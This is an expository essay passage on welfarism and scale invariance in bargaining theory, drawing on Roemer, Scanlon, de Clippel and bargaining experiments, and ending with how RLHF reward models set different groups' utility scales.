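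If both crops grew in proportion to the water, the triangle would be the same, and utilities of (1/2, 1/2) would mean that each farmer got half the water. A rule that always splits the water evenly gives utilities of (1/2, 1/2) in that case and (2/3, 1/3) in the other, so it isn't welfarist. An arbitrator who thinks the farmers have equal claims to the water needs a rule that isn't welfarist.

### Roemer's objection and Scanlon's reply

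In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer criticized bargaining theory as an approach to justice. He concluded that principles of justice must consider the "names" of goods, meaning which goods people are dividing, and not only how much utility they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the point that utilities contain too little information. From utilities alone, we can't tell which agreement the parties would reach if they had equal budgets and traded with each other. As in the antivenom case, both scale-invariant solutions lead to a coin toss for a prize, even if party 1 would win one dollar and party 2 would win ten.

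Roemer's article also contains a theorem about people who want to equalize resources instead of welfare. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, explains the example behind it. Andrea and Bob both eat corn, but Bob gets less utility from it because of his level of endorphins, chemicals that affect how good he feels. Someone who wants equal resources may not care about Bob's utility as such. But if endorphins are a hidden resource and Bob has too few, equality of resources seems to require giving him more corn.

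Roemer turned this thought into an axiom of consistency of resource allocation across dimensions. Suppose people have already received some goods, and the remaining goods now offer the same utilities as in a simpler problem without the earlier ones. The axiom requires dividing the remaining goods as we would in the simpler problem. Only rules that equalize welfare satisfy both this axiom and conditions such as efficiency and the requirement that nobody's utility fall when resources increase. So equality of resources amounts to equality of welfare if Roemer's axioms describe it correctly.

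Scanlon replies that the axioms contain welfarism from the start. Someone who believes in equal resources would object if an increase in total resources left a person with a smaller bundle, but needn't object if it lowered that person's utility. The consistency axiom is also much broader than the story that motivates it, because it applies whenever the utilities match, however the goods are related. Some goods might affect others, as endorphins affect the taste of corn, or only go well with them, as cheese does with crackers, or have nothing to do with them. The natural reason to treat all these cases alike is that utility already includes everything relevant to justice, which a defender of equal resources denies.

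Chen and Maskin support this reply by pointing out that, for the problems Roemer considers, his consistency axiom implies welfarism. Roemer's theorem therefore doesn't refute equality of resources. But this hardly helps bargaining theory, since Scanlon agrees with Roemer that the names of goods matter.

### Nash's axioms for actual goods

In *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990), Roemer tested whether Nash's theorem still holds without welfarism. He described each problem by the parties' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a fallback and a set of lotteries over a fixed list of alternatives. He then restated Nash's axioms for such problems, including scale invariance, and found that they "hardly restrict" the outcome. Suppose we pick any number of problems and choose an efficient lottery for each, without directly contradicting an axiom. Some rule will then match all our choices,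 satisfy every axiom and respond continuously to changes in the problem.

Nash's proof doesn't carry over to problems that describe the goods, because it relies on replacing one problem with another that has the same utilities. When the goods are described, independence applies only when we remove actual agreements, and symmetry applies less often. If party 1 can win one dollar and party 2 can win ten, swapping the parties changes the problem, even though we can rescale their utilities to make it look symmetric.

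De Clippel's 2009 version of the axioms, which applies to bundles of goods and lotteries over them, also permits many rules at first. One of them finds the certain sum of money that each party considers as good as its lottery, and makes the smaller sum as large as possible. If both parties value money in proportion to its amount, party 1 gets its dollar with probability 10/11 and party 2 gets its ten dollars with probability 1/11, so each party's lottery is worth about 91 cents to it. This rule compares sums of money instead of utilities, so changing a utility scale doesn't affect it.

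No agreement in this problem pays anyone 91 cents, so the rule depends on how the parties rank something they can't get. De Clippel excludes such rules by requiring that preferences over unavailable bundles don't matter. Together with his other axioms, this condition forces a coin toss between any two prizes. To see how, suppose a rule gave party 1 its dollar with probability 0.7 and party 2 its ten dollars with probability 0.3.

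1. No agreement pays 25 or 75 cents, so preferences over these sums can't affect the outcome. We can therefore suppose that, for each party, 25 cents is worth a quarter of its own prize and 75 cents is worth three quarters of it.
2. Add two agreements. One pays party 1 75 cents and party 2 25 cents, and the other pays the reverse. The parties can already get the same utilities from lotteries over the prizes, so the outcome must still be worth 0.7 of its prize to party 1 and 0.3 to party 2. A 90% chance of the first new agreement and a 10% chance of the second gives exactly this.
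3. Remove the two prizes. By independence, the 90–10 lottery is still a solution.
4. The parties now have the same preferences over the sums on offer, and their positions are interchangeable. Treating them alike requires a 50–50 lottery, which contradicts step 3.

The same argument rules out every probability except 1/2, although the added sums must be further apart for more extreme probabilities. Nash's proof then works again, because the triangle that encloses the feasible set represents a choice between two prizes. Welfarism therefore follows from the axioms and need not be assumed, at least for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The published version, *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (de Clippel 2015), extends the result to some preferences that violate expected utility theory.

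The premise is redundant only for someone who accepts the extra condition. De Clippel gives a good reason to accept it when we want to predict negotiations. If every possible outcome of a negotiation is a feasible agreement, preferences over anything else can't affect what rational bargainers do. But an arbitrator who accepts the condition has to ignore most of the evidence of need, as the antivenom case showed.

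Roemer later made the two-prize example starker by using a silver dollar and a Rolls-Royce. He expected the parties to agree on a much larger chance for the dollar. De Clippel answers that he would let the other person have the car for certain, because knowing that he had made this possible would be worth more to him than a dollar. But his model assumes selfish parties, so his answer doesn't defend the coin toss.

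For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the repair works only if the parties can bargain over more than one good, because with money alone another rule satisfies the same axioms. That rule starts from a coin toss between the parties' best outcomes. It then divides any further improvement, measured in fractions of their largest gains, in proportion to the size of their best prizes. In the example with three agreements, suppose party 1's best outcome is £10 and party 2's is £30. Party 2's fraction rises three times as fast as party 1's, so party 2 ends up with 71% of its largest gain and party 1 with 57%, instead of two thirds each. If one party's best outcome is a bicycle and the other's is a piano, the rule has to measure both in terms of some bundle of goods. This may require the parties' preferences over unavailable options, which de Clippel's condition excludes.

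Chen and Maskin derive the egalitarian solution, which equalizes people's utilities, without assuming welfarism. They show that it is the only solution that is efficient, gives equal utilities to people with identical utility functions, and never makes either person worse off when production technology improves. They add that we could equalize utilities without explicitly comparing people by setting each person's best outcome under any possible technology to 1. But this is the zero–one normalization applied to a wider range of outcomes, and it still treats those best outcomes as equal.

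### Agreements that self-interested people would accept

A defender of bargaining theory can answer Roemer by denying that need gives a person a separate claim. In Gauthier's theory and other theories of justice as mutual advantage, a person's need counts only when it affects what they prefer, what they can offer or how they would manage without an agreement. The hiker's need for the antivenom therefore counts if he can pay, but otherwise it gives the collector no self-interested reason to concede.

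This approach gives both parties a reason to comply, and it explains why utilities seem sufficient, since a self-interested party judges an agreement by its own preferences. But as with the musicians' evenings, many agreements are acceptable to both sides, and the parties may choose among them partly for reasons other than their preferences. The two farmers would both prefer half the water to none, and might split it evenly because that is the obvious division. Mutual advantage therefore doesn't establish welfarism. It also provides nothing for someone whose cooperation nobody needs, and Sen's starving workers were close to that position.

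Ken Binmore, an economist who also starts from self-interest, thinks such a theory needs comparisons. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have "little or no substantive content" if we couldn't compare units of utility. He gets his comparisons from what he calls empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, I might prefer being the collector without the bottle to being the hiker without the dose.

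The idea comes from Harsanyi, and Adler (2014) explains it in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. An observer imagines being in various people's positions and ranks the lives they might lead, including lotteries over those lives. If the observer is indifferent between gaining one unit of utility as party 1 and gaining two as party 2, this ranking sets an exchange rate between the two parties' utilities. Harsanyi supposed that observers would agree. Binmore needs such agreement too, and looks for its source in biological and social evolution.

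*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) begins with food sharing, which insures animals against hunger. On this account, human fairness norms also help groups share benefits without fighting, and people who grow up with the same norms come to compare one another's gains in similar ways. The rates at which they weigh one person's gains against another's reflect their society's history and need not measure how much good those gains do each person.

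In the example with three agreements, suppose a long period of bargaining has led to C, where the gains are 8 and 6, and people have come to regard gains in the ratio 8:6 as fair. The norm then selects C, as the Nash solution does. If party 2's best outcome now improves from 10 to 16, the Nash solution moves to (6.4, 8), but a norm that keeps the old ratio still selects C. Party 1 therefore keeps the 1.6 units it would have lost in new bargaining. If the norm later adjusts to the new balance of power, the fair ratio becomes 6.4:8 and party 1 loses this protection.

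So Binmore's comparisons can restrain bargaining power for a while, but power may have produced them. A society that has long treated one caste's claims as ten times as weighty as another's might share an empathetic preference with the same weighting. Binmore (2001) calls the defence of using our inherited sense of fairness "entirely pragmatic", and compares using it to doing household repairs with whatever tools are in the toolbox. That defence supports using a norm people already accept, but a member of the lower caste would want a reason to accept this one.

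### Neutrality and need

Refusing to compare people's utilities can be a form of respect. Scanlon imagines a society in which people hold different religions, some more demanding than others. If justice required equal welfare, someone with an especially burdensome or guilt-inducing faith could claim compensation. Scanlon finds this odd because believers don't regard their convictions as bad luck, and compensation might destroy the point of the burden. He thinks justice requires protection from discrimination and a fair opportunity to worship, and that the state should not be concerned with how satisfied people are with their religion.

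But Scanlon still compares people's situations. He looks for interests that people with different preferences share, such as food, shelter and education, and asks how well each person's resources serve those interests. An arbitrator who took this approach could count freedom from pain as a shared interest and give more tablets to patient 1, without having to give more wine to the person who enjoys it less.

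A fairness test can use facts about goods and still ignore need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test called no-envy, under which a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. The test needs only each person's ranking of the bundles, so it avoids comparing utilities. It isn't welfarist, because utilities alone aren't enough to determine who envies whom. Giving each patient six tablets passes the test. Giving patient 1 nine tablets and patient 2 three fails because patient 2 would rather have nine, even though only this division gives the patients equal relief. An arbitrator who prefers it has to judge that relief matters more than an equal number of tablets.

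One objection is that this judgment imposes the arbitrator's values. Patient 2 may care more about pain than patient 1 does, and a wine lover may care more about wine than most people care about an hour without a headache. Scanlon accepts that any list of shared interests needs a defence, and that people can argue it leaves out something important to them. In his view, "I would strongly prefer it" is a weak argument for changing the list until the person explains what interest is at stake. The parties may still disagree, but they can argue about their reasons for wanting the goods, and the utilities in a bargaining problem leave those reasons out.

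Suppose the two patients disagree about this. Patient 1 asks for equal relief, and patient 2 says they have equal claims to the tablets and should get six each. An arbitrator who refuses to compare their needs and applies the Nash solution awards six each, as patient 2 asked. This might be the right award if the patients had agreed beforehand not to raise their medical needs, or if the arbitrator had no authority to consider those needs. But patient 1 made no such agreement, and is entitled to hear why getting twelve hours less relief than patient 2 doesn't count against the award.

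## Experiments on utility, money and need in bargaining

Experiments can show whether people accept scale invariance when they bargain, but not whether it is right. Even if every participant ignored the units, patient 1's complaint would still need an answer. But if an arbitrator who recommends a scale-invariant solution also claims that the parties would have agreed on it anyway, or that both will regard it as neutral, experiments can test that claim.

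In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's conditions on thirty pairs of male undergraduates, seated face to face. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide and got none of it if they couldn't agree. All ten split it equally. Another ten pairs did the same task, but one player could get at most 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give that player 37.5 cents, because the two players' largest possible gains are 60 cents and a dollar. All ten still split the money equally, as the Nash solution requires.

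The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth two cents each to player 1 and one cent each to player 2. If we treat money as utility, this problem differs from the first only in its units, so both scale-invariant solutions give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to player 1 and 30 cents to player 2. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to player 1 and 40 to player 2, so each player earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their utilities whenever they can, but add that such behaviour doesn't undermine the logic of an axiom. Kalai responded to their finding with a 1977 theorem that leads to solutions with a fixed ratio of gains.

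Money isn't utility, as the earlier examples with risk-averse bargainers showed, but risk aversion alone is unlikely to explain this result. If both players' utility were the square root of their money, the Nash solution would still give them 30 chips each. Risk aversion alone could explain the result only if player 1 were much more risk averse than player 2 in all ten pairs, even though the students in the other two groups had split their dollar equally.

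### Lottery tickets and hidden prizes

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had players bargain over lottery tickets, which let them change the money at stake without having to guess how people value it. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes the experiment, which they first published in 1979. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal cash prize and otherwise won nothing. If the players didn't agree, neither won anything.

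Each player therefore had only two possible results, as the hiker and the collector did with the antivenom. We can set the utility of winning to 1 and of not winning to 0, so a player's utility is their share of the tickets. This is true whether the player is cautious or reckless, and for a prize of any size. Raising one player's prize can only change the unit of that player's utility, so a scale-invariant solution must divide the tickets the same way.

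The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged typed messages without knowing who their opponents were. Each played four games. In two, both prizes were $1, and in the other two, player 1 could win $1.25 and player 2 could win $3.75. One game of each kind limited player 2 to 60% of the tickets. Some players knew both prizes and others knew only their own.

When the prizes were equal and there was no limit, the players divided the tickets equally on average, whatever they knew. With unequal prizes, players who knew only their own prize still came close to an equal division. But when they knew both prizes, player 1's share was on average 34.6 percentage points larger than player 2's, or about 67% to 33% if they used all the tickets. A division of 75% to 25% would have equalized their expected winnings, so they went roughly two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected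 winnings.

This finding is harder to reconcile with bargaining theory than the poker chip result. The utilities were the same whether or not the players knew each other's prizes, so a rule that uses only the feasible set and the fallback can't explain why the agreements differed.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews two further experiments that help explain the difference. In the first, the prizes were chips that the players could exchange for money. Players who knew how many chips the other might win, but not what those chips were worth, tended to divide the tickets equally even when one prize contained more chips. Players departed from equal chances only when they also knew the chips' cash value. They could have cited the number of chips in an argument just as easily, so they seem to have thought that money mattered in a way that chips did not.

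The second experiment, reported in full in Roth and Murnighan's *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), gave one player a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes, and whether each player knew what the other had been told. Agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew about the $20. If the players with the larger prize had simply wanted a fair result, they would probably have given up tickets even when they alone knew the difference. It seems that the player with the smaller prize had to ask for equal expected winnings.

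Roth and Schoumaker propose that this information changes what bargainers expect of each other. They imagine a player who has played many games against the experimenters' confederates, all of whom let him take 80% of the money. A new opponent who knows his record would take a risk by demanding more than 20%, because the player now reasonably expects to get 80%. Similarly, bargainers might agree on equal money because each expects the other to insist on it. In that case, the experiments are better evidence of which agreements people can coordinate on than of what they believe is just.

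Which quantity people equalize also depends on what they can see. In the new experiment in their 1982 paper, Roth and Malouf had players divide chips under a rule that player 1's chips plus twice player 2's could total at most 150. Compared with dividing 100 chips one for one, this multiplies player 1's possible chips by 1.5 and player 2's by 0.75. A scale-invariant solution would therefore change a split of 50 chips each into 75 and 37.5. But players who knew only the cash value of their own chips mostly took 50 each. Scale invariance failed even though the players couldn't see what each other's chips were worth, because both could still count the chips.

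Some pairs knew that each chip was worth one cent to player 1 and three cents to player 2. Of their 41 efficient agreements, 37 gave the players equal chips, equal money or a division between the two. These pairs could see both measures of equality, and many compromised between them.

### Chicken farms in Paris and Tokyo

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, compared several solutions over a wider range of problems. They recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. Each participant owned a virtual chicken farm and had five minutes to agree with an anonymous partner on how to divide 150 hens. They could chat, make and withdraw numerical offers, or walk away. The hens laid eggs, which the experimenters bought for one euro cent or one yen each, and an on-screen calculator showed what both farms would earn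 from any division.

The 12 treatments differed in how many eggs each farm's hens laid, whether one farm paid tax on earnings above a certain level, and how many hens each participant would receive without an agreement. Participants changed partners between rounds. About 86% of pairs agreed, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens.

In the first round the farms were identical, and each participant would get 30 hens if the pair failed to agree. In Paris 40 of the 51 pairs gave each farm 75 hens, and another four agreed on equal shares but left some hens unused. In Tokyo 50 of the 54 pairs gave each farm 75. In the next round one farm's hens laid two eggs instead of one, and nothing else changed. Scale invariance requires the same division of hens as before, but most pairs that reached an agreement gave 50 hens to the more productive farm and 100 to the other, so that each got 100 eggs.

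Navarro and Veszteg tested scale invariance across all the rounds with a regression that controlled for taxes, fallbacks and earlier earnings. One extra egg per hen on a participant's own farm reduced their share by about 16 hens, while one on their partner's farm raised it by about 20. Under scale invariance, both effects should be zero, and the data clearly reject this. Direct comparisons between treatments gave the same result in three of four pairs. In the fourth, the less productive farm had the better fallback, which probably hid the effect.

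They tested how well the solutions predicted individual agreements by counting exact matches and measuring each solution's average distance from the agreements. Two of the rules in the table are new. Equal division gives both participants the same earnings and, unlike the egalitarian solution, ignores the fallback. Deal-me-out does the same unless that would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback and the partner gets the rest.

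| Solution | Agreements that match it | Average distance from agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Proportional to the fallbacks | 19.3% | 23.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the solutions sometimes coincide. This overlap makes the two scale-invariant solutions look more accurate than they are. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has 134 matches and Nash's has 292, but 90 of each are equal splits from the first round, where the farms were identical. Equal division has the most matches but does badly on distance, because some fallbacks were so unequal that many pairs ended up far from an equal split.

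Deal-me-out has the smallest average distance, and it uses the fallback only as a minimum. The Nash solution also measures gains from the fallback, so in an untaxed round an extra hen in someone's fallback should raise their share by half a hen. The measured effect was less than a tenth of a hen in the rounds where equal earnings left nobody below their fallback, and larger in the others. Participants mostly didn't give a partner more for having a better fallback unless equal earnings would have left that partner below it.

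In five treatments, equal earnings would have left one participant with less than their fallback. Some participants accepted equal earnings anyway, but the share of such agreements fell as the sacrifice this required grew.

| Fallbacks | Equal earnings | Part of fallback given up | Agreements with equal earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 and 60, or 90 and 30 | 100 or 75 | 17% | 32% |
| 180 and 30 | 100 | 44% | about 19% |
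| 180 and 30, with a tax on the poorer farm | about 69 | 62% | none |

A few participants accepted deals worth 80 less than the 180 they could have had by walking away. Others went without a deal rather than get less than their partner. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the participant with the lower fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when offered more than their fallback.

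Scale invariance failed again when Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 42 people in each city, replacing the hens with tokens and the taxes with exchange rates. This version removed the story about farms and taxes, which might have encouraged people to think about fairness.

### Private information and changes of zero

*On welfarism and scale invariance* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025) reports a later experiment that also varied what the parties knew about each other. Scale invariance held when the relevant information was private. This fits the earlier lottery results and resembles the defence of the antivenom coin toss based on ignorance. People treat two claims alike when they can't tell how much is at stake for the other person, but many stop once they can.

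Bargains were also generally robust to changes of zero, such as adding a fixed sum to everything a party might get, including its fallback, but not to changes of unit, such as doubling what it earns from each item. A rule that strictly equalized total earnings would respond to both changes, so participants were probably not applying one. But invariance to changes of zero is the less controversial part of scale invariance. Even the egalitarian solution has it, since it uses only gains over the fallback.

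In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) had buyers and sellers agree on both a quantity of a good and a payment. When buyers had plenty of tokens, the Nash and egalitarian solutions gave the same result. When buyers had too few tokens to pay for the most profitable quantity, an extra unit of the good was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller. The Nash solution therefore gave the buyer the larger gain, while the egalitarian solution kept the gains equal. The evidence strongly favoured equal gains.

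Duffy and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Galeotti and co-authors in which pairs chose among a few fixed divisions. Many participants chose an unequal division with the largest total over an equal one, even when the equal one was efficient. Navarro and Veszteg likewise report in *How robust is the equal split* (2025) that bargainers put equality first when efficient agreements are hard to find and efficiency first when they are easy to find. These results count against a simple theory of equal splits, but they don't support scale invariance, since adding up two people's earnings also requires a common unit.

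### Concern for equality as part of utility

A defender of scale invariance can object that these results don't refute it. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents whatever a person prefers, and a person may prefer equality. If participants care about how much their partners earn, it is a mistake to measure their utility by their own earnings.

A small concern for equality is enough to reconcile the poker chips with the Nash solution. Suppose each player's utility is their own earnings in cents, minus a fifth of the difference between the two players' earnings. At 20 chips for player 1 and 40 for player 2, both earn 40 cents and the product of their utilities is 1,600. If player 1 gets one more chip, the earnings are 42 and 39, the utilities are 41.4 and 38.4, and the product falls to about 1,590. If player 1 gets one chip fewer, the product falls to about 1,511. So the Nash solution is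 the division that all ten pairs chose. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still favour player 1, with about 53 cents to 34.)

With such preferences, doubling the value of player 1's chips changes how unequal each division is as well as the unit, so the experiment doesn't test scale invariance for these players. The same objection applies to the lottery tickets. If players care about each other's winnings, they have four possible results to consider (only player 1 wins, only player 2 wins, both win or neither wins), and a player's share of the tickets no longer determines their utility. Navarro and Veszteg acknowledge this problem in their 2025 study, where they assume that participants are selfish.

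We can explain almost any agreement by choosing suitable preferences after seeing it, so we should check whether the same preferences explain behaviour in more than one bargain. For the farms, suppose the participant with a fallback of 180 loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of inequality. Walking away leaves a difference of 150, so accepting 100 each is better for them only if this loss per unit is above 80/150, or about 0.53. The threshold is 0.74 in the taxed version, and 0.25 or 0.33 in the two treatments with a smaller sacrifice. Equal agreements were less common where the threshold was higher, as we would expect if people differ in how much they dislike inequality.

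The objection is a good one. These experiments show that scale invariance fails as a rule about money, but they can't show that it fails for people's full preferences. The failure for money matters because economists often apply the Nash solution to wages or profits without measuring anyone's concern for equality.

The defence also leaves the comparison between people to the parties instead of the arbitrator. If a scale-invariant solution selects 40 cents each because both players dislike unequal pay, the outcome depends on the players comparing their payments. Anyone can check whether payments are equal, but equal payments needn't mean equal welfare. In these experiments, 40 cents counted the same whether a student was rich or poor.

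### Dividing grapefruit by need and by taste

Bargainers may follow their own interests or their guesses about what a partner will accept. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) instead used people's ethical judgments to evaluate several ways of dividing goods, including utilitarianism and rules based on bargaining. Their respondents had no stake in the answer, which put them closer to an arbitrator's position.

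A related survey, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith as justly as possible. In each version, the two men differed in at most one respect. Smith might need more grapefruit than Jones, for example, or have different tastes, or believe that grapefruit are less nutritious than Jones believes them to be.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents divided the same fruit differently when they were told about needs than when they were told about tastes. The painkillers and the wine differ in the same way. A rule that uses only utilities can't treat needs and tastes differently when the utilities are the same, even if it compares utilities between people.

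We can't defend a purely utility-based rule here by adding the respondents' concern for equality to the utilities, as we did with the poker chips, because the respondents aren't parties to the division and the rule uses only the parties' utilities. We could suppose that Jones and Smith themselves care about need, but the question includes no such concern, and the respondents can judge the division without assuming it.

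The respondents may still have been wrong. Perhaps they underestimated how much a strong taste matters to someone, or assumed that needs are easier to verify. The second explanation would make their judgments a sensible policy for an arbitrator with limited information, but it wouldn't show that tastes matter less when the arbitrator knows about them for certain.

The version about beliefs raises a further difficulty. Smith might value grapefruit less than Jones does because he wrongly thinks they contain few nutrients, or because he dislikes the flavour. His choices among lotteries and his utilities could be the same in both cases. An arbitrator who wants to give him what he needs, despite his mistake, has to find out why he values the fruit less.

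## How learning from human feedback sets each group's utility scale

The arbitrator dividing grapefruit could ask Smith why he values them less than Jones does. But a company that trains one AI system for many people usually has only a record of which responses they chose. It uses these choices to learn numbers that work much like utilities. If two groups want the system to behave differently, the size of these numbers can determine which group gets its way.

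### From choices to rewards

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, and then usually improve its responses through reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a learned function that scores responses by predicted human preference.
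3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on average, with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version, called the reference model.

Step 2 requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains. If two responses have rewards r(x) and r(y), the probability that someone prefers x to y is

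1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To get rewards from choices, we solve for the difference. If people choose x with probability p, then

r(x) − r(y) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Choices determine only differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the zero is arbitrary, as it is for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The unit is not arbitrary, because doubling a difference of 1 would raise the predicted frequency of choosing the preferred response from 73% to 88%, which the data would contradict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) traces the unit to the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about how noisy people's choices are. A more general model divides the difference by a number s that measures this noise, and the Bradley–Terry model sets s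 to 1. One unit of reward is therefore the difference at which people choose their preferred response 73% of the time, whoever they are and however much the choice matters to them.

Nash measured Mr. Smith's utility for a Buick by the risks he would take, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would measure it by how consistently he chooses. If he picked a Cadillac over the Buick every time, the difference in reward would be infinite, even if he preferred the Cadillac only slightly.

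### When one group chooses more consistently

Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses x and y. Group 1 prefers x 90% of the time, and group 2 prefers y 60% of the time. The reward differences are ln 9 = 2.20 for group 1 and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for group 2. If a developer trains a separate reward model for each group and adds the rewards, x's total is 1.79 higher than y's, and group 1's preference counts more than five times as much as group 2's.

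This would make sense if group 2 had less at stake, but its 60% could have other causes. Its members might care a great deal but find the responses hard to compare, or they might be tired. If their choices are 5.4 times as noisy as group 1's, the two groups' preferences are equally strong, and if they are any noisier, y should win. Members might also disagree with one another. If 60% of them always choose y and 40% always choose x, 0.41 doesn't describe any member, because each one's preference is perfectly consistent.

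Noise of this kind is common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two collections of human ratings and finds that typical annotators, not just a few unreliable ones, routinely treat similar prompts inconsistently. Asking the same people the same question several times would help to separate noise from disagreement, but most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the mix of annotators behind a dataset requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

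Group 1's 90% is just as ambiguous. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two corrections the same importance. The consistency of people's choices may reflect how easy a difference is to see more than how much it matters.

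Developers often pool everyone's choices and train a single reward model. Here x wins 65% of the pooled comparisons, which gives a difference of 0.62. The average of the two groups' separate differences is 0.90, also in favour of x. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains the gap. Under certain assumptions about the data, pooling weights each person by the variance of their choices, p(1 − p). This variance is 0.09 for someone who chooses one response 90% of the time and 0.24 for someone who chooses it 60% of the time, so pooling reduces the influence of people who choose more consistently.

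This can reverse the result. In a version of their example, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by 10 units. The option's average utility is −2.3, but users choose it 51% of the time, so the pooled reward model gives it the higher reward. Aouad and his co-authors regard this as a bias against people who care strongly. That conclusion depends on their assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If the 30% are merely better at telling the options apart, pooling may not be unfair to them.

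### What a bargaining solution or standardization would change

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would remove the effect of the factor of 5.4 between the groups' utility scales. Suppose that failing to agree would be as bad for each group as always getting the response it likes less. If the system gives x with probability p, the groups' expected gains are 2.20p and 0.41(1 − p). Both solutions set p to 1/2, as in the antivenom example. The noise in group 2's choices therefore doesn't affect the result, but neither would a real difference in stakes.

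With more than two responses, some assumptions about noise remain. Suppose group 2 prefers y to a third response, z, 55% of the time and z to x 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then places z halfway between x and y. In a bargaining solution, this means that group 2 values z as much as a coin toss between x and y, although nobody asked the group about coin tosses. A uniform level of noise doesn't affect z's position relative to x and y, but noise that differs between comparisons can. For example, group 2's fatigue from reading long responses can change the outcome of a scale-invariant solution.

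A simpler remedy is to standardize each group's rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, group 1's rewards for x and y become +1 and −1, and group 2's become −1 and +1. Each response's rewards now sum to 0, so the two responses tie. This is the equal-variance rule that MacAskill and his co-authors favoured for moral theories. It replaces the assumption of equal noise with an assumption of equal spread.

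The result depends on which rewards go into the standard deviation. Suppose that on a second prompt group 1 prefers one response 55% of the time and group 2 prefers the other 88% of the time. If we standardize each prompt separately, the groups tie on both. If we standardize over both prompts together, measuring rewards from each prompt's average, group 1 wins the first prompt by 2.82 to 0.56 and group 2 wins the second by 2.77 to 0.26. Each group gets its preferred response on the prompt where its own choices are more consistent. Standardizing over both prompts doesn't require us to assume that the two groups are equally noisy, but we still have to assume that each group chooses more consistently when it has more at stake.

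Engineers already standardize rewards for technical reasons. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines two automatic reward signals and finds that, without separate standardization, one has roughly ten times as much influence on training as the other. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) instead keeps the combined reward intact, because scaling each component separately changes its weight and can change which outputs rank highest. These engineers can test whether their weights make the system more accurate or more successful at its tasks, but no such test shows how much one group's wishes should count against another's.

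Whitfill and Slocum also suggest standardizing people's answers. They collected about 25,000 judgments in which annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and they propose dividing each annotator's figures by that person's standard deviation. They justify this by a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a constant makes no difference. The theorem concerns a single preference, and they say they want to learn the developer's preference, not aggregate different people's. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects annotators' reports if they are all reporting the same preference on different scales, but if they are reporting their own interests, it determines how much each person's interests count.

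### A shared penalty brings the comparison back

Scale invariance can also fail because of the penalty in step 3. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the usual objective, which maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for divergence from the reference model, with a coefficient β that controls the trade-off. The divergence is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. If we use this objective as group i's utility for a language model π, we get

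Uᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ] − βD(π),

where E[rᵢ] is the expected reward of π's responses for group i, and D(π) is the divergence of π from the reference model.

Now multiply group i's rewards by a positive number c. The new utility is

cE[rᵢ] − βD(π) = c(E[rᵢ] − (β/c)D(π)).

The factor c outside the brackets only changes the unit, but inside them β has become β/c. The group now appears to care less about divergence relative to rewards, so its ranking of possible models can change. To change only the unit, we would have to multiply β by c as well.

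In the example, suppose the reference model gives x 80% of the time and y 20% of the time, and let β = 0.2. With group 2's rewards on their original scale, its ideal model gives y about two thirds of the time. If we multiply those rewards by 5.4 to correct for noise and keep β the same, its ideal model gives y almost always. The correction therefore does more than change the unit, since a change of unit alone would leave the group's ideal model the same.

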